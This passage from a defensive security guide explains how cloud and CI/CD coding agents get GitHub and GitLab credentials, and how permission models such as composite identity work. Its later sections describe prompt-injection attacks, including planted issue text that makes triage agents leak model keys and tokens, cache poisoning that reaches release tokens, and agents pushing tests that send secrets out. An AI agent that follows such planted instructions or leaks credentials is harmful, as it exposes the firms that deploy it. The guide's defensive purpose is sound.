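| Claude Code on the web | Depends on the connection; can be the user's | On Anthropic's servers, outside the session | Repositories the connection covers; one branch per session (October 2025) | Restricted (October 2025) | – |
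| Mistral's Vibe Code Web | The user's | – | Repositories open to both the user and Mistral's App; branches – | – | The user, on the pull request |
| Amp, in an orb | The user's or Amp's bot | Fetched for each Git command, never written to disk | Any repository the user's GitHub connection can write to; branches – | – | The user or Amp, as the team chooses |
| Cursor, on its own machines | Cursor's GitHub App | – | Repositories where the App is installed; branches – | – | – |

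Anthropic's proxy protects the GitHub token well against theft by keeping it off the agent's machine. A manipulated agent can't leak the token, but it can still ask the proxy to push. When Anthropic launched the service in October 2025, it said the proxy also checked whether a push was going to the session's own branch. Without such a check, hiding the token would do little to limit the agent's changes.

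Amp's agent can reach much more than Copilot's. If Ana used it for the date test, a planted instruction could lead it to push to repositories unrelated to "billing", whichever name appeared on the commits.

Vendors also differ in when the agent can read other secrets. In 2025, OpenAI's Codex cloud made secrets available to setup scripts and removed them before the agent started. It also blocked internet access by default while the agent worked. This is stricter than Copilot's design, but an agent that needs a registry token halfway through a task won't have it. Codegen, another coding agent vendor, injects secrets into the sandbox while the agent runs code. Codegen's *Repository Secrets* tells customers to use only staging credentials and never to store production keys there, which is good advice for any cloud agent whose commands can read its secrets.

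### A connection that outlasts the session

Before an outside vendor's agent can work on "billing", someone has to connect the vendor to GitHub. The connection remains after the session ends, and it usually gives the vendor access to more than any one task needs.

An organisation's owner installs a GitHub App on either selected repositories or all of them. The vendor holds the App's private key and uses it to request an installation token when a session starts. That token may last only an hour and cover only the "billing" repository, but the key can produce new tokens for every repository where the App is installed, including those of the vendor's other customers. If Ana's firm chose "All repositories", a thief with the key could reach all 40 of the firm's repositories, plus any it creates later.

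Administrators understandably choose that option because otherwise they have to add each new repository by hand. Installing an agent is also becoming easier. GitHub says partner companies now offer "agent apps" on its marketplace, which customers install like any other GitHub App. The firm should review the repository list for these apps as carefully as it would for a build tool with write access.

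The other kind of connection is a stored authorisation from a user. Docker, for example, lets users enter a GitHub token when they launch an agent sandbox. The sandbox uses the token to clone private repositories and push changes, and Docker's launcher saves it for later. If Ana entered her personal access token, the saved copy would give access to her 25 repositories, even if she ran only one session on "billing". Removing a saved token from a vendor's service doesn't necessarily revoke it at GitHub, as with the terminal setup for Claude Code described earlier.

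Attackers have exploited connections of this kind. In April 2022, GitHub reported that someone had stolen user authorisations issued to two development services, Heroku and Travis CI, and used them to download data from dozens of organisations. Neither service was an AI agent. Having connected their accounts at some point was enough to expose the victims, even if they ran nothing.

A firm that limits each session to one branch but installs the vendor's App everywhere has therefore protected itself against a manipulated agent, but not against a breach at the vendor. To reduce the risk from a breach, it should install the App only where people use the agent and revoke unused connections on GitHub itself.

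### Automations that nobody starts

Since June 2026, users have also been able to set up automations that start Copilot cloud agent without anyone assigning it each task (GitHub, *Schedule and automate tasks with Copilot cloud agent*, 2026). The user writes a prompt once and chooses whether the agent starts on an hourly, daily or weekly schedule, when an issue is opened, or when a pull request is opened or updated. In August, GitHub added the option to start the agent when a comment contains text the user has chosen (GitHub, *Trigger Copilot automations with comments*, 2026).

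Anyone with write access to a non-public repository can create an automation there. The creator also selects the agent's tools, and GitHub's *About Copilot automations* describes this selection as the main way to control what an automation can do. If Ana wants Copilot to sort new issues by type, it needs the tool for changing labels but not the one for pushing code. Without the push tool, a planted instruction can't make it push anything. Copilot can suggest tools based on the prompt, but Ana should remove any that the task doesn't need. The automation can access the repository's Agents secrets whichever tools she selects.

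By default, automations ignore events caused by people without write access, so a new issue from Marek wouldn't start one. An administrator can allow such events in a repository by turning off the setting "Only allow automations to be triggered by users with write access", according to GitHub. Text from people the firm has no reason to trust could then start an agent that nobody is watching.

Even with the setting on, the filter checks who caused the event, and that person didn't always write the text. If Ana schedules a daily automation to review all open issues, the schedule starts it, and it may well read Marek's description along with the others. She shouldn't assume the default keeps all untrusted text away from the agent.

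GitHub attributes an automation's work to its creator, who also pays for the usage. This changes the answer to Zhade's question about whose directive counts. When Ana assigns an issue, she is responsible because she started that session. If she creates an automation that updates the documentation whenever someone comments "update docs", and her colleague Ben writes the comment, GitHub still attributes the result to Ana. She wrote the instructions, although Ben's comment triggered the work and may have influenced it.

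Other people may find it hard to review those instructions. GitHub stores automations outside the repository, so changes to a prompt don't go through a pull request or appear in the version history. Not even administrators can see another user's automation. However, GitHub's *Creating automations with Copilot cloud agent* explains that anyone who can read the repository can see the sessions an automation starts, including the prompt and the logs, so an administrator can find out what it does only after it has run. GitHub says it has begun to roll out shared automations, which teams can build and maintain together. These should make it easier for colleagues to notice a bad prompt.

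One automation can also start another, for instance by opening an issue. GitHub acknowledges this and relies on the workflow approval step to stop such a chain from running builds automatically. That step wouldn't stop a chain in which the agents only open and label issues. An automation is much less likely to start a chain if it has no tool for creating issues or pull requests.

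## Combining the user's permissions with the agent's

When Ana starts an agent in a vendor's cloud, the code host could check her permissions, the agent's or both. The choice matters when their permissions differ. If the agent's account can read the firm's payroll code and Ana's can't, she might get the code by asking the agent. If Ana can delete a repository, an agent with her permissions could delete it by mistake.

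### Impersonation, service accounts and delegation

With *impersonation*, the agent uses a token that identifies only the user. The host can't distinguish the agent's requests from the user's, so it applies the user's permissions and records the user's name. An agent in Ana's terminal works this way, and so do some cloud agents. *How We Built Accountable Identity For Shuni, Our AI Coding Agent* describes an internal agent at Descope, which sells identity software. Each engineer connects a GitHub account once, and on every run Shuni fetches a short-lived token for the engineer who asked for the work. Descope calls this delegation, and its own logs link the token to the agent's run. But it is close to impersonation, because GitHub records that the engineer made the change.

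Descope rejected a shared bot account because the bot would have needed enough access for any engineer's request, and every change would have appeared under the bot's name. With user tokens, Descope can stop Shuni from acting for an engineer who leaves by removing one connection. However, Shuni gets more access when someone more senior starts it. Descope plans to add a rule limiting which repositories Shuni can change.

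With a *separate service account*, the host can identify only the agent, so it can't apply the permissions of the person who made the request. Whoever operates the agent has to decide who may use it. On gitlab.com, for example, Cursor's cloud agents push as a bot user that belongs to a single project, according to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*. Such a narrow account limits the damage an agent can do.

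With *delegation*, the token identifies both the user and the agent, so the host can record that the agent acted for Ana and check both sets of permissions. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards, argues that plain OAuth pushes developers towards reusing the user's token or giving the agent a broad, permanent key. Both make it harder to tell who was responsible for an action.

### How a token identifies both parties

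*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the main standard for delegation. It defines how software can swap one token for another at an *authorisation server*, the system that issues tokens.

Suppose the software running Ana's agent needs a token for the code host. It sends the server a *subject token*, which represents Ana, and can add an *actor token*, which represents the agent. It can also specify the service and permissions it needs. The server validates the tokens, applies its own policy and, if the policy allows the request, issues a new token. Ana's subject token may contain a `may_act` statement naming who can act for her, and the server can check whether the agent matches it.

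If the software sends only the subject token, the result can't be delegation. The new token has Ana in its `sub` (subject) field and no mention of the agent. If the software sends both, the server can issue a token with contents like these:

```json
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "scope": "read_code push_branch"
}
```

The `act` (actor) field shows that the agent is acting for Ana. But the server may leave it out even when it receives an actor token, so checking a setup requires looking inside a token the server has issued. The standard also lets the server decide which permissions to grant, so a token can name both Ana and the agent without being limited to the permissions they share.

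When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the token can record the whole chain by placing one `act` field inside another. Jones and colleagues specify that the receiving service must base its decision only on the main contents of the token and the current actor; earlier actors are included only for information. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, adds that recording a chain doesn't reduce the permissions at each step. If Ana's agent hands work to a second agent with broader access, the first agent's limits don't automatically carry over.

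Cancelling Ana's original token also doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's, because the standard doesn't link the two after the exchange. A firm that wants both cancelled together has to build that feature or buy a product that includes it.

Products also represent delegation in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because existing standards don't define one that works across token types. It is an individual's draft, so a buyer can't assume that products follow it.

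### When the agent has more access than the user

Okta, another vendor of identity software, demonstrated what can happen when a server doesn't check the user's permissions. *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes Okta's test with a salary database and three invented employees. Charlie, an engineer, may read only his own salary. Alice, who plans pay, may read everyone's salary. Bob, who runs finance, may read and change everyone's salary. Each employee's agent made three requests, each for more access than the last.

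In one version, Okta registered the agent as an ordinary application with its own permissions, and the agent obtained tokens through the exchange described above. The server granted every permission the agent requested. Charlie's agent received permission to read every salary and then to change them, and Alice's received permission to change them. The tokens named Charlie and Alice as their subjects, but the permissions came from the application. Anyone who read only the subject field in a log would have thought that Charlie was entitled to the whole salary ledger.

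In the other version, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a protocol that Okta helped write. The server checked the user as well as the agent and refused all three of those requests. Bob's agent got everything it asked for in both versions, as it should have. The server refused excessive requests instead of narrowing them, so when Charlie's agent asked for his own salary and everyone else's together, it received neither.

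Okta sells a product that solves the problem it demonstrates here. The protocol and the check on the user changed between the versions, although Okta says that only the identity model did. Since the token exchange standard leaves permissions to the server, a different server could have refused Charlie in the first version. The test shows that a firm can make this mistake while using a recognised standard, but it doesn't measure how often firms do.

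This is the confused deputy problem again. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case between two agents, but in Okta's test the low-privileged party was a person.

The remedy is to allow an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. In mathematical terms, the agent's *effective permission* is the intersection of two sets:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

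Charlie can only read his own salary, so an agent acting for him can do nothing else, even if its own account allows more. The intersection also protects Bob, because an agent whose account can only read salaries can't change them even when Bob starts it.

A system can apply this rule without putting two names on the work, as Mistral's cloud agent does.

### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab is a code host whose *projects* each hold a repository with its issues and settings. It applies the intersection rule to *flows*, which are agent tasks that run on CI/CD runners. GitLab wanted an agent to have no more access than the person using it but still appear as a separate account. It already had service accounts, but *Composite Identity for Service Accounts*, the original feature proposal, explains that users could not be attached to them.

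Its solution was a token that belongs to the service account and carries the user's ID among its scopes, for instance `user:123`. The token identifies the same two parties as the earlier example, but there Ana was the subject and the agent appeared in an extra field. According to GitLab's developer guide *Composite Identity*, GitLab authorises a request only if both the service account and the user have access to the resource.

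GitLab allows a request only if both the user and the service account have access, as GitLab (2025) explained in *Improve AI security in GitLab with composite identities*. For example, it refuses if the service account can open a project but the user can't, or if the user can read a confidential issue but the service account can't. GitLab repeats the check for every API request, whereas Okta's server decided when it issued the token.

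When a firm enables a flow for a project, GitLab creates a service account and adds it to the project with the Developer role, according to GitLab's *Composite identity*. A Developer can push code, and a Maintainer has further permissions, such as creating the triggers that start flows. If Ana, a Maintainer, starts the flow, GitLab applies the more restrictive of the two roles, so the flow works as a Developer and can't create a trigger. GitLab attributes the resulting merge request (its term for a pull request) to Ana, which affects who may approve it.

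The same rule determines which projects the flow can reach. If Ana's firm used GitLab and kept all its projects private, the result might look like this:

| Project | Ana's role | Service account's role | What the flow can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | Maintainer | Developer | Work as a Developer |
| contracts | Developer | Developer | Work as a Developer |
| handbook | Reporter (can read code but not push) | Developer | Work as a Reporter |
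| payroll | None | Developer | Nothing |
| website | Developer | None | Nothing |

Ana can't use the flow to read "payroll", and the flow can't use her access to change "website". But if Ana starts the flow to fix the date test in "billing", it can also change code in "contracts", even if she has never used the flow there.

When a request is refused, the same error code appears whichever account lacks permission. It's better to find out which account caused the refusal before giving the service account a higher role, because that raises the limit for everyone who uses the flow.

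### Where the rule stops helping

Composite identity doesn't cover Agentic Chat, GitLab's conversational agent, in the editor or on the website. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists the human user as Chat's only identity. If Ana asks Chat in her editor to fix the test, it works with her Maintainer permissions, has unrestricted network access and can use her working folder. GitLab relies on her to approve terminal commands and changes made through its interface. The limits on a GitLab agent therefore depend on where she starts it.

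Scheduled automations have no user whose permissions can be included in the check. When someone sets up a flow to run every Monday, GitLab creates a dedicated service account, and GitLab's *Triggers* describes that account's role as the only limit on what the flow can do. The flow can then cause the kind of leak that intersecting permissions prevents. For example, a flow that summarises old issues might read a confidential one and repeat its contents in an ordinary issue, where people without access to the original can read them.

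GitLab also never gives these accounts the Owner role. If someone lowers the role of the flow's usual account, GitLab lowers the scheduled account's role to match before the next run. GitLab's *Enable SAs to run system-triggered Duo flows without composite identity*, the code change that first allowed runs without a user, limited the token to one hour and excluded service accounts that cover a whole GitLab installation. But the scheduled account can still reach any other project that someone adds it to, so a firm should keep it in the one project where it works.

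Flows that start in response to an event, such as a new issue, do have a user, because GitLab requires a person to cause the event. The protection depends on who that person is. An Owner of the firm's top-level group can access every project in it, so only the service account's memberships limit which projects the flow can reach. GitLab adds a built-in flow's service account to every project where built-in flows are turned on. If Ana's firm turned them on for all 40 projects, a flow that an Owner started for "billing" could reach all 40. If Ana started it, the flow could still push code to the 25 projects she can write to, while Copilot cloud agent can push to only one repository per task.

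A shared configuration file can also let one user use another's access. Flows can run setup commands from a file in the project. These commands run with the credentials of the person who starts the flow, rather than those of the person who wrote them. Suppose Ben can edit this file in "billing" but can't read "contracts". He could add a command that copies code from "contracts" and wait for Ana to start a flow. GitLab would allow the copy because Ana and the service account both have access. According to GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution*, the setup commands also run outside the sandbox that normally contains the agent. GitLab recommends preventing direct pushes to the main branch and requiring specific people to approve changes to the file.

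### Permission doesn't show purpose

Even when GitLab checks the right two accounts, it doesn't check whether an action serves the task. Suppose Marek, who can read "billing" but not "contracts", reports the date bug and includes an instruction to copy a price list from "contracts" into a comment. If Ana starts the flow on his issue and the agent follows the instruction, both checks pass, and Marek can read the price list in "billing". The rule would have blocked the copy if Marek had started the flow himself, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the text the agent reads.

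*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) attributes part of this problem to the way OAuth describes permissions. A scope such as `files.read` doesn't specify which documents the task needs, who may receive their contents, or that access should end when the task does. *Bounded Agents* adds that two reasonable permissions can be dangerous together. For example, a token that lets an agent read documents and send email doesn't forbid it from emailing a confidential document to an outsider. Ana's flow has the same problem if it can read "contracts" and comment on "billing".

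Limiting the agent to permissions that both it and the user have is only a partial defence against prompt injection. An agent following a planted instruction can't use access that only one of the two accounts has, but it can use everything they share. GitLab lists prompt injection as a remaining threat and recommends giving each agent only the tools it needs. For example, a flow that fixes tests may not need a tool for posting comments, though without one it can't ask a question on the issue.

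Some researchers want to match permissions to each task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of this work, describes proposals that choose a token's scopes by comparing their meaning with the task. Another proposal ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation. These proposals would address the objection more directly, but the survey notes that choosing the scopes may depend on a model. If that model reads Marek's issue to work out what the task needs, he may be able to influence its choice too.

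Ana's firm can get part of the benefit under the existing rule by giving the service account few permissions, since the intersection can never include more than that account may do. GitLab creates a separate service account for each custom flow. If the firm builds a flow for fixing tests and enables it only in "billing", the flow can't open "contracts", no matter who starts it or what Marek writes. It could still push harmful code to a branch of "billing", because its job requires permission to push there.

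## Running an agent in a CI/CD pipeline: workflow tokens, triggers and secrets

Ana's firm already has a GitHub Actions workflow that tests "billing" on every push and pull request, and it could start a coding agent in the same way. Someone adds a file to the repository's `.github/workflows` folder that lists the events that start a job and the steps it runs, one of which starts the agent. The firm decides what the agent receives through this file and its Actions settings, whereas GitHub decides most of this for Copilot cloud agent. Some of those Actions settings are years older than the use of language models in build jobs.

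### The workflow token

When the firm turns on Actions for a repository, GitHub installs a GitHub App there. Before each job, GitHub issues an installation token for that App and gives it to the job as GITHUB_TOKEN. The token has permissions only in the repository that contains the workflow, so an agent running in a job in the "billing" repository can't use it to change the "contracts" repository. The token stops working when the job ends, which is after at most six hours on GitHub's own runners. On a self-hosted runner, a machine the firm operates itself, a job can last five days, but GitHub refreshes the token for no more than 24 hours.

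A `permissions` block in the workflow file sets what the token can do, either for the whole workflow or for one job. For example, `contents: read` lets the token read the code, and `contents: write` lets it push as well. If the block lists any permission, GitHub withholds the ones it doesn't list.

Without a block, the token gets the default permissions for the organisation or repository, which depend partly on when it was created. Houwing (2026), in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, says GitHub originally gave every workflow a token that could read and write almost everything in the repository. In February 2023, GitHub made the default read-only for new organisations and repositories. Older ones keep the broad default until an administrator changes it. Microsoft's *Control access and usage of actions in your enterprise* recommends the read-only setting, which is under "Workflow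 Permissions" in the organisation's Actions settings. If Ana's firm joined GitHub in 2019, its agent may well have a token that can push code, even though nobody chose to allow that. The "Set up job" part of a run's log lists the permissions the token actually had.

An *action* is a packaged step that a workflow can reuse, often written by someone outside the firm. GitHub warns that any action can read the workflow token, even if the workflow doesn't pass it to the action. The firm therefore has to limit the token itself, not just leave it out of an agent action's inputs.

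Some tasks need more access than the workflow token provides, such as fetching code from a second private repository. For these, the firm can create its own GitHub App or store a personal access token as a secret. The personal token is quicker to set up but much riskier. If Ana stored hers in "billing", an agent there could reach her 25 repositories under her name, no matter who started the job.

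### Secrets, the model key and cloud roles

A job receives a repository or organisation secret only if its workflow file refers to that secret. An agent that runs in its own job therefore need not receive the firm's deployment key. If the agent is instead a step in the job that deploys "billing", it runs on the same machine as the deployment steps and may be able to read credentials they have left there.

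The agent's job normally needs a credential to call the model. Anthropic's Claude Code Action, which runs Claude Code inside a workflow, accepts either an API key or a token tied to a Claude subscription. The quick setup command saves one of these as a repository secret. If Claude Code on Ana's laptop already has an API key, the command reuses it, so workflow runs that other people start could be billed to her key. For a secret that several repositories share, Anthropic recommends an API key over a subscription token, because the subscription belongs to one person. Deleting the secret from GitHub doesn't revoke the key.

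A job may also need access to the firm's cloud account. The older method is to store a permanent cloud key as a secret. OpenID Connect (OIDC) makes the stored key unnecessary:

1. The workflow grants the job the permission `id-token: write`.
2. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement that identifies the repository, the branch and other details of the run.
3. The job sends the statement to the cloud provider.
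4. The provider verifies GitHub's signature and compares the details with a rule the firm has written. If they match, it returns temporary credentials for a role.

Despite its name, the `id-token: write` permission only lets the job request these statements, and doesn't let it change anything on GitHub. Any program in the job can normally request them, including a command the agent runs. The firm's rule at the cloud provider determines what the agent can obtain. If the rule for the production role accepts every job from "billing", the agent's job can take on that role too, even though nobody mentioned production in its workflow file.

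Limiting the rule to the main branch still lets in jobs started by a comment or a schedule, because they run from the default branch, which is usually main. It is safer to tie the role to a GitHub *environment*, a named set of secrets and rules that a job has to request, and to have only the deployment job request it.

OIDC can also replace the model key. Anthropic can exchange a job's signed statement for access to Claude under a service account. A firm that uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can authenticate to those providers in the same way.

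### How the trigger determines exposure

The same agent with the same prompt can be fairly safe or highly vulnerable, depending on the event that starts it. In the table below, "configured" means the token has the permissions granted by the `permissions` block or the default.

| Trigger | Who can cause a run | Whose text the agent may read | Token and secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| `pull_request` from a branch in the repository | People with write access | The author's, plus anything the author copied in | Configured token; secrets available |
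| `pull_request` from a fork of a public repository | Anyone, though some runs wait for approval | Anyone's | Read-only token; no other secrets |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who can open a pull request | Anyone's who can open one | Configured token; secrets available |
| `issues` and `issue_comment` | Anyone who can open an issue or comment | Everyone's who wrote in the issue | Configured token; secrets available |
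| `schedule` | Nobody at the time | Depends on what the prompt tells it to read | Configured token; secrets available |

"Anyone" means any GitHub user if the repository is public. In a private repository such as "billing", it means people with read access, including Marek.

A *fork* is a person's own copy of a repository, which lets them propose changes without write access to the original. When a stranger opens a pull request from a fork, the `pull_request` trigger uses a workflow file that the stranger may have edited. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, this is why GitHub withholds secrets and makes the token read-only. The restriction also stops many agents from working. For example, a review agent that needs a stored model key can't review a stranger's pull request, because the job never receives the key.

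Maintainers who want such reviews are therefore tempted to use `pull_request_target`. It responds to the same pull requests, but takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch and gives the job access to the repository's secrets. GitHub added it in 2020 so that workflows could label and comment on outside contributions. The usual mistake is to have the job fetch the contributor's code and run it. If the job runs `make test`, for instance, it executes whatever commands the contributor put in the Makefile, with access to the repository's token and secrets. Security researchers call this a "pwn request".

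GitHub has restricted the trigger several times since late 2025, so older setup guides may be wrong:

- Since 8 December 2025, the workflow file always comes from the default branch, according to GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* (2025). Before that, an attacker could choose an old branch that still had a vulnerable version of the file.
- In June 2026, version 7 of GitHub's `checkout` action, which copies code to the runner, began refusing to fetch a fork's pull request in these jobs. GitHub scheduled the same change to older supported versions for July.
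- From 2 December 2026, GitHub will block the trigger by default in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it, according to GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026). Private and internal repositories aren't affected.

GitHub advises maintainers who use the trigger that a job should only inspect the contributor's code as data. That is good advice for an ordinary program, but neither it nor the checkout restriction protects an agent from prompt injection.

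Issue and comment triggers have had less attention. The default block doesn't apply to them, and GitHub (2026) states that the new checkout behaviour doesn't cover `issue_comment`. Yet sorting new issues is one of the most obvious jobs to give an agent, and it puts a stranger's text in the same job as the repository's secrets. The job needs very few permissions, perhaps only `issues: write`, and no secret except the model credential.

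Agents that run on a schedule can still read text written by strangers, as Copilot's automations can. GitHub runs scheduled workflows only from the default branch and attributes each run to a user, usually the person who last changed the schedule. That person may never have read the agent's prompt.

### Identity options in Claude Code Action

By default, Claude Code Action works on GitHub with a token for Anthropic's Claude GitHub App rather than the workflow token. It uses the job's signed statement to obtain that token, which is why its standard workflow file includes `id-token: write`. The firm can supply a different token through the `github_token` input.

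| Token | Account on GitHub | What limits it | Does a push start other workflows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude App token (default) | Claude's App | The App's permissions | Yes |
| Workflow token | GitHub's Actions bot | The `permissions` block | No |
| Token from the firm's own App | The firm's App | The permissions the firm gave the App | Yes |

The `permissions` block limits only the workflow token. If Ana writes `contents: read` in the workflow file and leaves the action on its default, the agent may still be able to push code, because it pushes with the App's token. A reviewer who reads only the workflow file could miss this.

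The action uses three of the App's permissions, which let it read and write code, issues and pull requests. But the same App also serves Anthropic's other GitHub features, so an owner who installs it must accept all the permissions it requests. If Anthropic requests more later, GitHub asks the owner to approve them and keeps the old permissions in place until then. A firm that wants to grant only the three that the action uses can create its own App, but Anthropic's separate code review product requires the official one.

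GitHub doesn't start new workflows in response to most events created with the workflow token, because a workflow that pushed code could otherwise restart itself forever. The usual tests therefore don't run on commits the agent pushes with that token. To fix this, Anthropic advises removing the workflow token and going back to the App, or supplying another App's token. Either change makes the tests run, but also lets the agent start other workflows.

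Before Claude starts, the action checks who triggered the run. On issue and pull request events, that user must have write access to the repository. If Marek, who lacks write access, writes "@claude fix this" under his bug report, the run fails. An administrator can exempt particular users with the `allowed_non_write_users` setting, but it works only if a `github_token` is also supplied. An agent that sorts issues from the public needs this exception because the people who file them rarely have write access. In that case, the firm should supply the workflow token and keep the `permissions` block short.

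The action also rejects bots unless the firm lists them in `allowed_bots`, which prevents two bots from triggering each other endlessly. Listing a bot can let in text from outside the firm. For example, Dependabot, GitHub's bot for updating dependencies, copies release notes from other projects into its pull requests. The check also applies to scheduled runs, which fail if an unlisted bot last changed the schedule.

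The write-access check, like GitHub's rule for Copilot, doesn't cover the author of the issue, so it matters a lot which tools the agent can use. When a workflow provides a plain-text prompt, Claude can't use the shell or GitHub's API until the firm allows specific tools.

OpenAI and Google offer similar actions, described here as of their 2025 releases. OpenAI's Codex action also required the person starting it to have write access, unless the firm listed exceptions. In OpenAI's example, the agent's job had a read-only token and a separate job posted the answer, so the agent never had permission to comment. GitHub Agentic Workflows, covered in the next section, uses a similar split. Google's Gemini action used the workflow token unless the firm supplied its own GitHub App. Conditions in the workflow file determined who could start the action, so a firm that wrote its own file had to include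 that check.

### Privileges gained by starting a workflow

An agent can obtain a pipeline's credentials without running in the pipeline. Suppose a cloud agent can only push to one branch of "billing". The firm's test workflow runs on every push, and its job receives the password for the staging database. If the agent changes a test to send the password to an outside address and pushes the change, the job will run that test. GitHub requires a separate permission before an App can edit workflow files, but that doesn't prevent the leak because the agent only needs to edit the test.

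*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) uses the term "privilege amplification" for when an agent can start workflows that have production credentials and permission to deploy, even if the agent's own machine is well isolated. In Goel's small experiment with GPT-5.1, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs that had no defence. This shows that secrets can leak this way, but the test environment was too simple to indicate how often they would in a real firm.

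If the agent can also edit workflow files, it can reach more than the test job's password. On a push, GitHub uses the workflow file in the commit that triggered the run, so a changed file can request any secret the repository has. To protect its deployment key, the firm can store it in an environment that accepts only jobs running from the main branch. GitHub will then refuse the key to a job that runs from the agent's branch. However, jobs triggered by `pull_request_target` pass this rule, because since December 2025 GitHub has checked the branch a job runs from, which for these jobs is the default branch.

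GitHub treats Copilot cloud agent like an outside contributor to an open source project, so workflows wait until a person clicks "Approve and run workflows". This slows down the work, because nobody knows whether the tests pass until then. In March 2026, GitHub added a repository setting that lets administrators skip the approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*).

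Skipping the approval is reasonable if the workflows that Copilot's changes start have a read-only token and no secrets, because running there gives the agent's code little extra access. In "billing", where the test job has a database password, the firm should keep the approval, and whoever approves a run should first read the changed tests and build scripts. This is easy to neglect because people want the test results before they review the code.

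Pushes with Claude's App token start workflows without this Copilot-specific step. A firm can restrict such agents with a newer control, described in GitHub's *Workflow execution protections*. By default, every user with write access can start workflows. The new rules, which entered public preview in June 2026, let an administrator specify which users, roles and Apps may do so, and for which events. The firm could let an agent push without letting it start workflows. It can first run the rules in a trial mode that shows what they would have blocked.

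GitHub also holds some runs it considers suspicious until someone approves them, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them*. A firm can't rely on this hold, because a changed test may look ordinary.

### A workflow for Ana's task

The following file lets Ana start Claude by commenting on the issue about the failing date test. It gives Claude the workflow token, which has only the two permissions listed and access to basic information about the repository. The file assumes that the test uses Python's built-in test module and needs no other packages.

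```yaml
name: Claude on request           # Name shown in the Actions tab
on:                               # Events that start the workflow
  issue_comment:                  # A comment on an issue or pull request
    types: [created]              # New comments only, not edits
jobs:                             # The work to do
  fix:                            # A separate job for the agent
    # Skip comments that don't mention Claude
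    if: contains(github.event.comment.body, '@claude')
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest        # A temporary machine from GitHub
    timeout-minutes: 15           # Stop the job after 15 minutes
    permissions:                  # Limits on the workflow token
      contents: write             # Read code, push commits, create branches
      issues: write               # Read, edit and comment on issues
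    steps:                        # What the job runs, in order
      # Copy the default branch of "billing" to the machine
      - uses: actions/checkout@v7
      # Check who commented, then start the agent
      - uses: anthropics/claude-code-action@v1
        with:                     # Inputs for the action
          # Use the workflow token instead of Claude's App
          github_token: ${{ github.token }}
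          # The credential that pays for the model
          anthropic_api_key: ${{ secrets.ANTHROPIC_API_KEY }}
          # Let the agent run this one test command
          claude_args: '--allowedTools "Bash(python3 -m unittest tests.test_dates)"'
```

`contents: write` is the broadest permission here. A token with this permission isn't limited to one branch, as Copilot's is, so the firm needs a rule that blocks direct pushes to the main branch. The permission also lets the agent use the token to send a `repository_dispatch` event, one of two exceptions to GitHub's rule that the workflow token can't start other workflows. If "billing" has a workflow triggered by that event, the agent could start it.

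The file leaves out `pull-requests: write`, so the agent can't open a pull request, and Ana opens one from the agent's branch. The agent's push doesn't start the firm's tests, but her pull request does, because GitHub attributes that event to her. She should therefore read the change before opening the pull request, for the same reason she would before approving Copilot's workflows.

The job also lacks `id-token: write`, so it can't request a cloud role. If the firm later replaces the API key with OIDC, it has to add that permission and check which roles would accept a job from this repository.

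The agent is allowed to run only one test command, but it can edit `tests/test_dates.py` first, so that command can execute any Python code the agent writes. Ana should assume that this code could read the model key and the workflow token. The token stops working within 15 minutes, but the key keeps working, so the firm should create a separate key for this workflow and set a low spending limit on it.

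The labels `@v7` and `@v1` also need attention before the firm relies on this file. The owners of those actions, or anyone who breaks into their accounts, can move a label to different code at any time. Replacing each label with the full identifier of a commit the firm has checked prevents a silent change, but someone then has to update the identifier when a security fix appears.

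## Attacks on pipeline agents and what each defence costs

By default, Ana's workflow starts Claude only for people who can already change "billing". Public projects often want an agent that also responds to strangers, for example by sorting their bug reports or reviewing their pull requests. Between December 2025 and August 2026, researchers disclosed four sets of attacks on such agents. In one case, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of a coding tool. A separate study tested the usual defences and recorded how much ordinary work each one prevented.

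### Agents that sort issues for strangers

In December 2025, the security vendor Aikido described an attack on workflows that paste the text of an issue, pull request or commit message into an agent's prompt. Its main example was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where an agent sorted new issues. According to Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, the agent could reach a key for the Gemini model, a Google Cloud access token and a workflow token with write access. It could run only four commands, but one of them edited issues. In Aikido's test, a planted instruction led the agent to write the model key and the workflow token into the issue, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

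Aikido used a private copy of the repository and test credentials, so it exposed none of Google's secrets. Google fixed the workflow within four days. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies had the same weakness, but it doesn't name them, and it sells a scanner that looks for the problem.

Daelman also warns that if a Claude Code Action workflow lets anyone start the agent, an attacker can almost always extract a privileged workflow token. Keeping the attacker's text out of the prompt doesn't prevent this, because Claude may fetch the issue with its own tools.

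The maintainers of Cline, an open-source coding agent, set up a workflow of this kind later that month. They had Claude sort new issues, gave it a shell and let any GitHub user trigger the workflow, as Rizwan explains in *Post-mortem* (2026). But they limited the workflow token to reading the code and writing to issues. The only other secret in the job was the key for the Anthropic model.

However, the issue job could write to the Actions *cache*, where jobs save files such as downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. The limits on Cline's token didn't prevent this, and workflows on the default branch share a cache. Anyone who controlled the issue job could therefore plant files that Cline's nightly release job would load and run.

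The nightly job held tokens for publishing Cline to npm and two extension marketplaces. Cline used them for test versions, but they also worked for production releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher and npm ties it to the package. Cline required a maintainer to approve production releases, but a thief with these tokens could publish without that approval.

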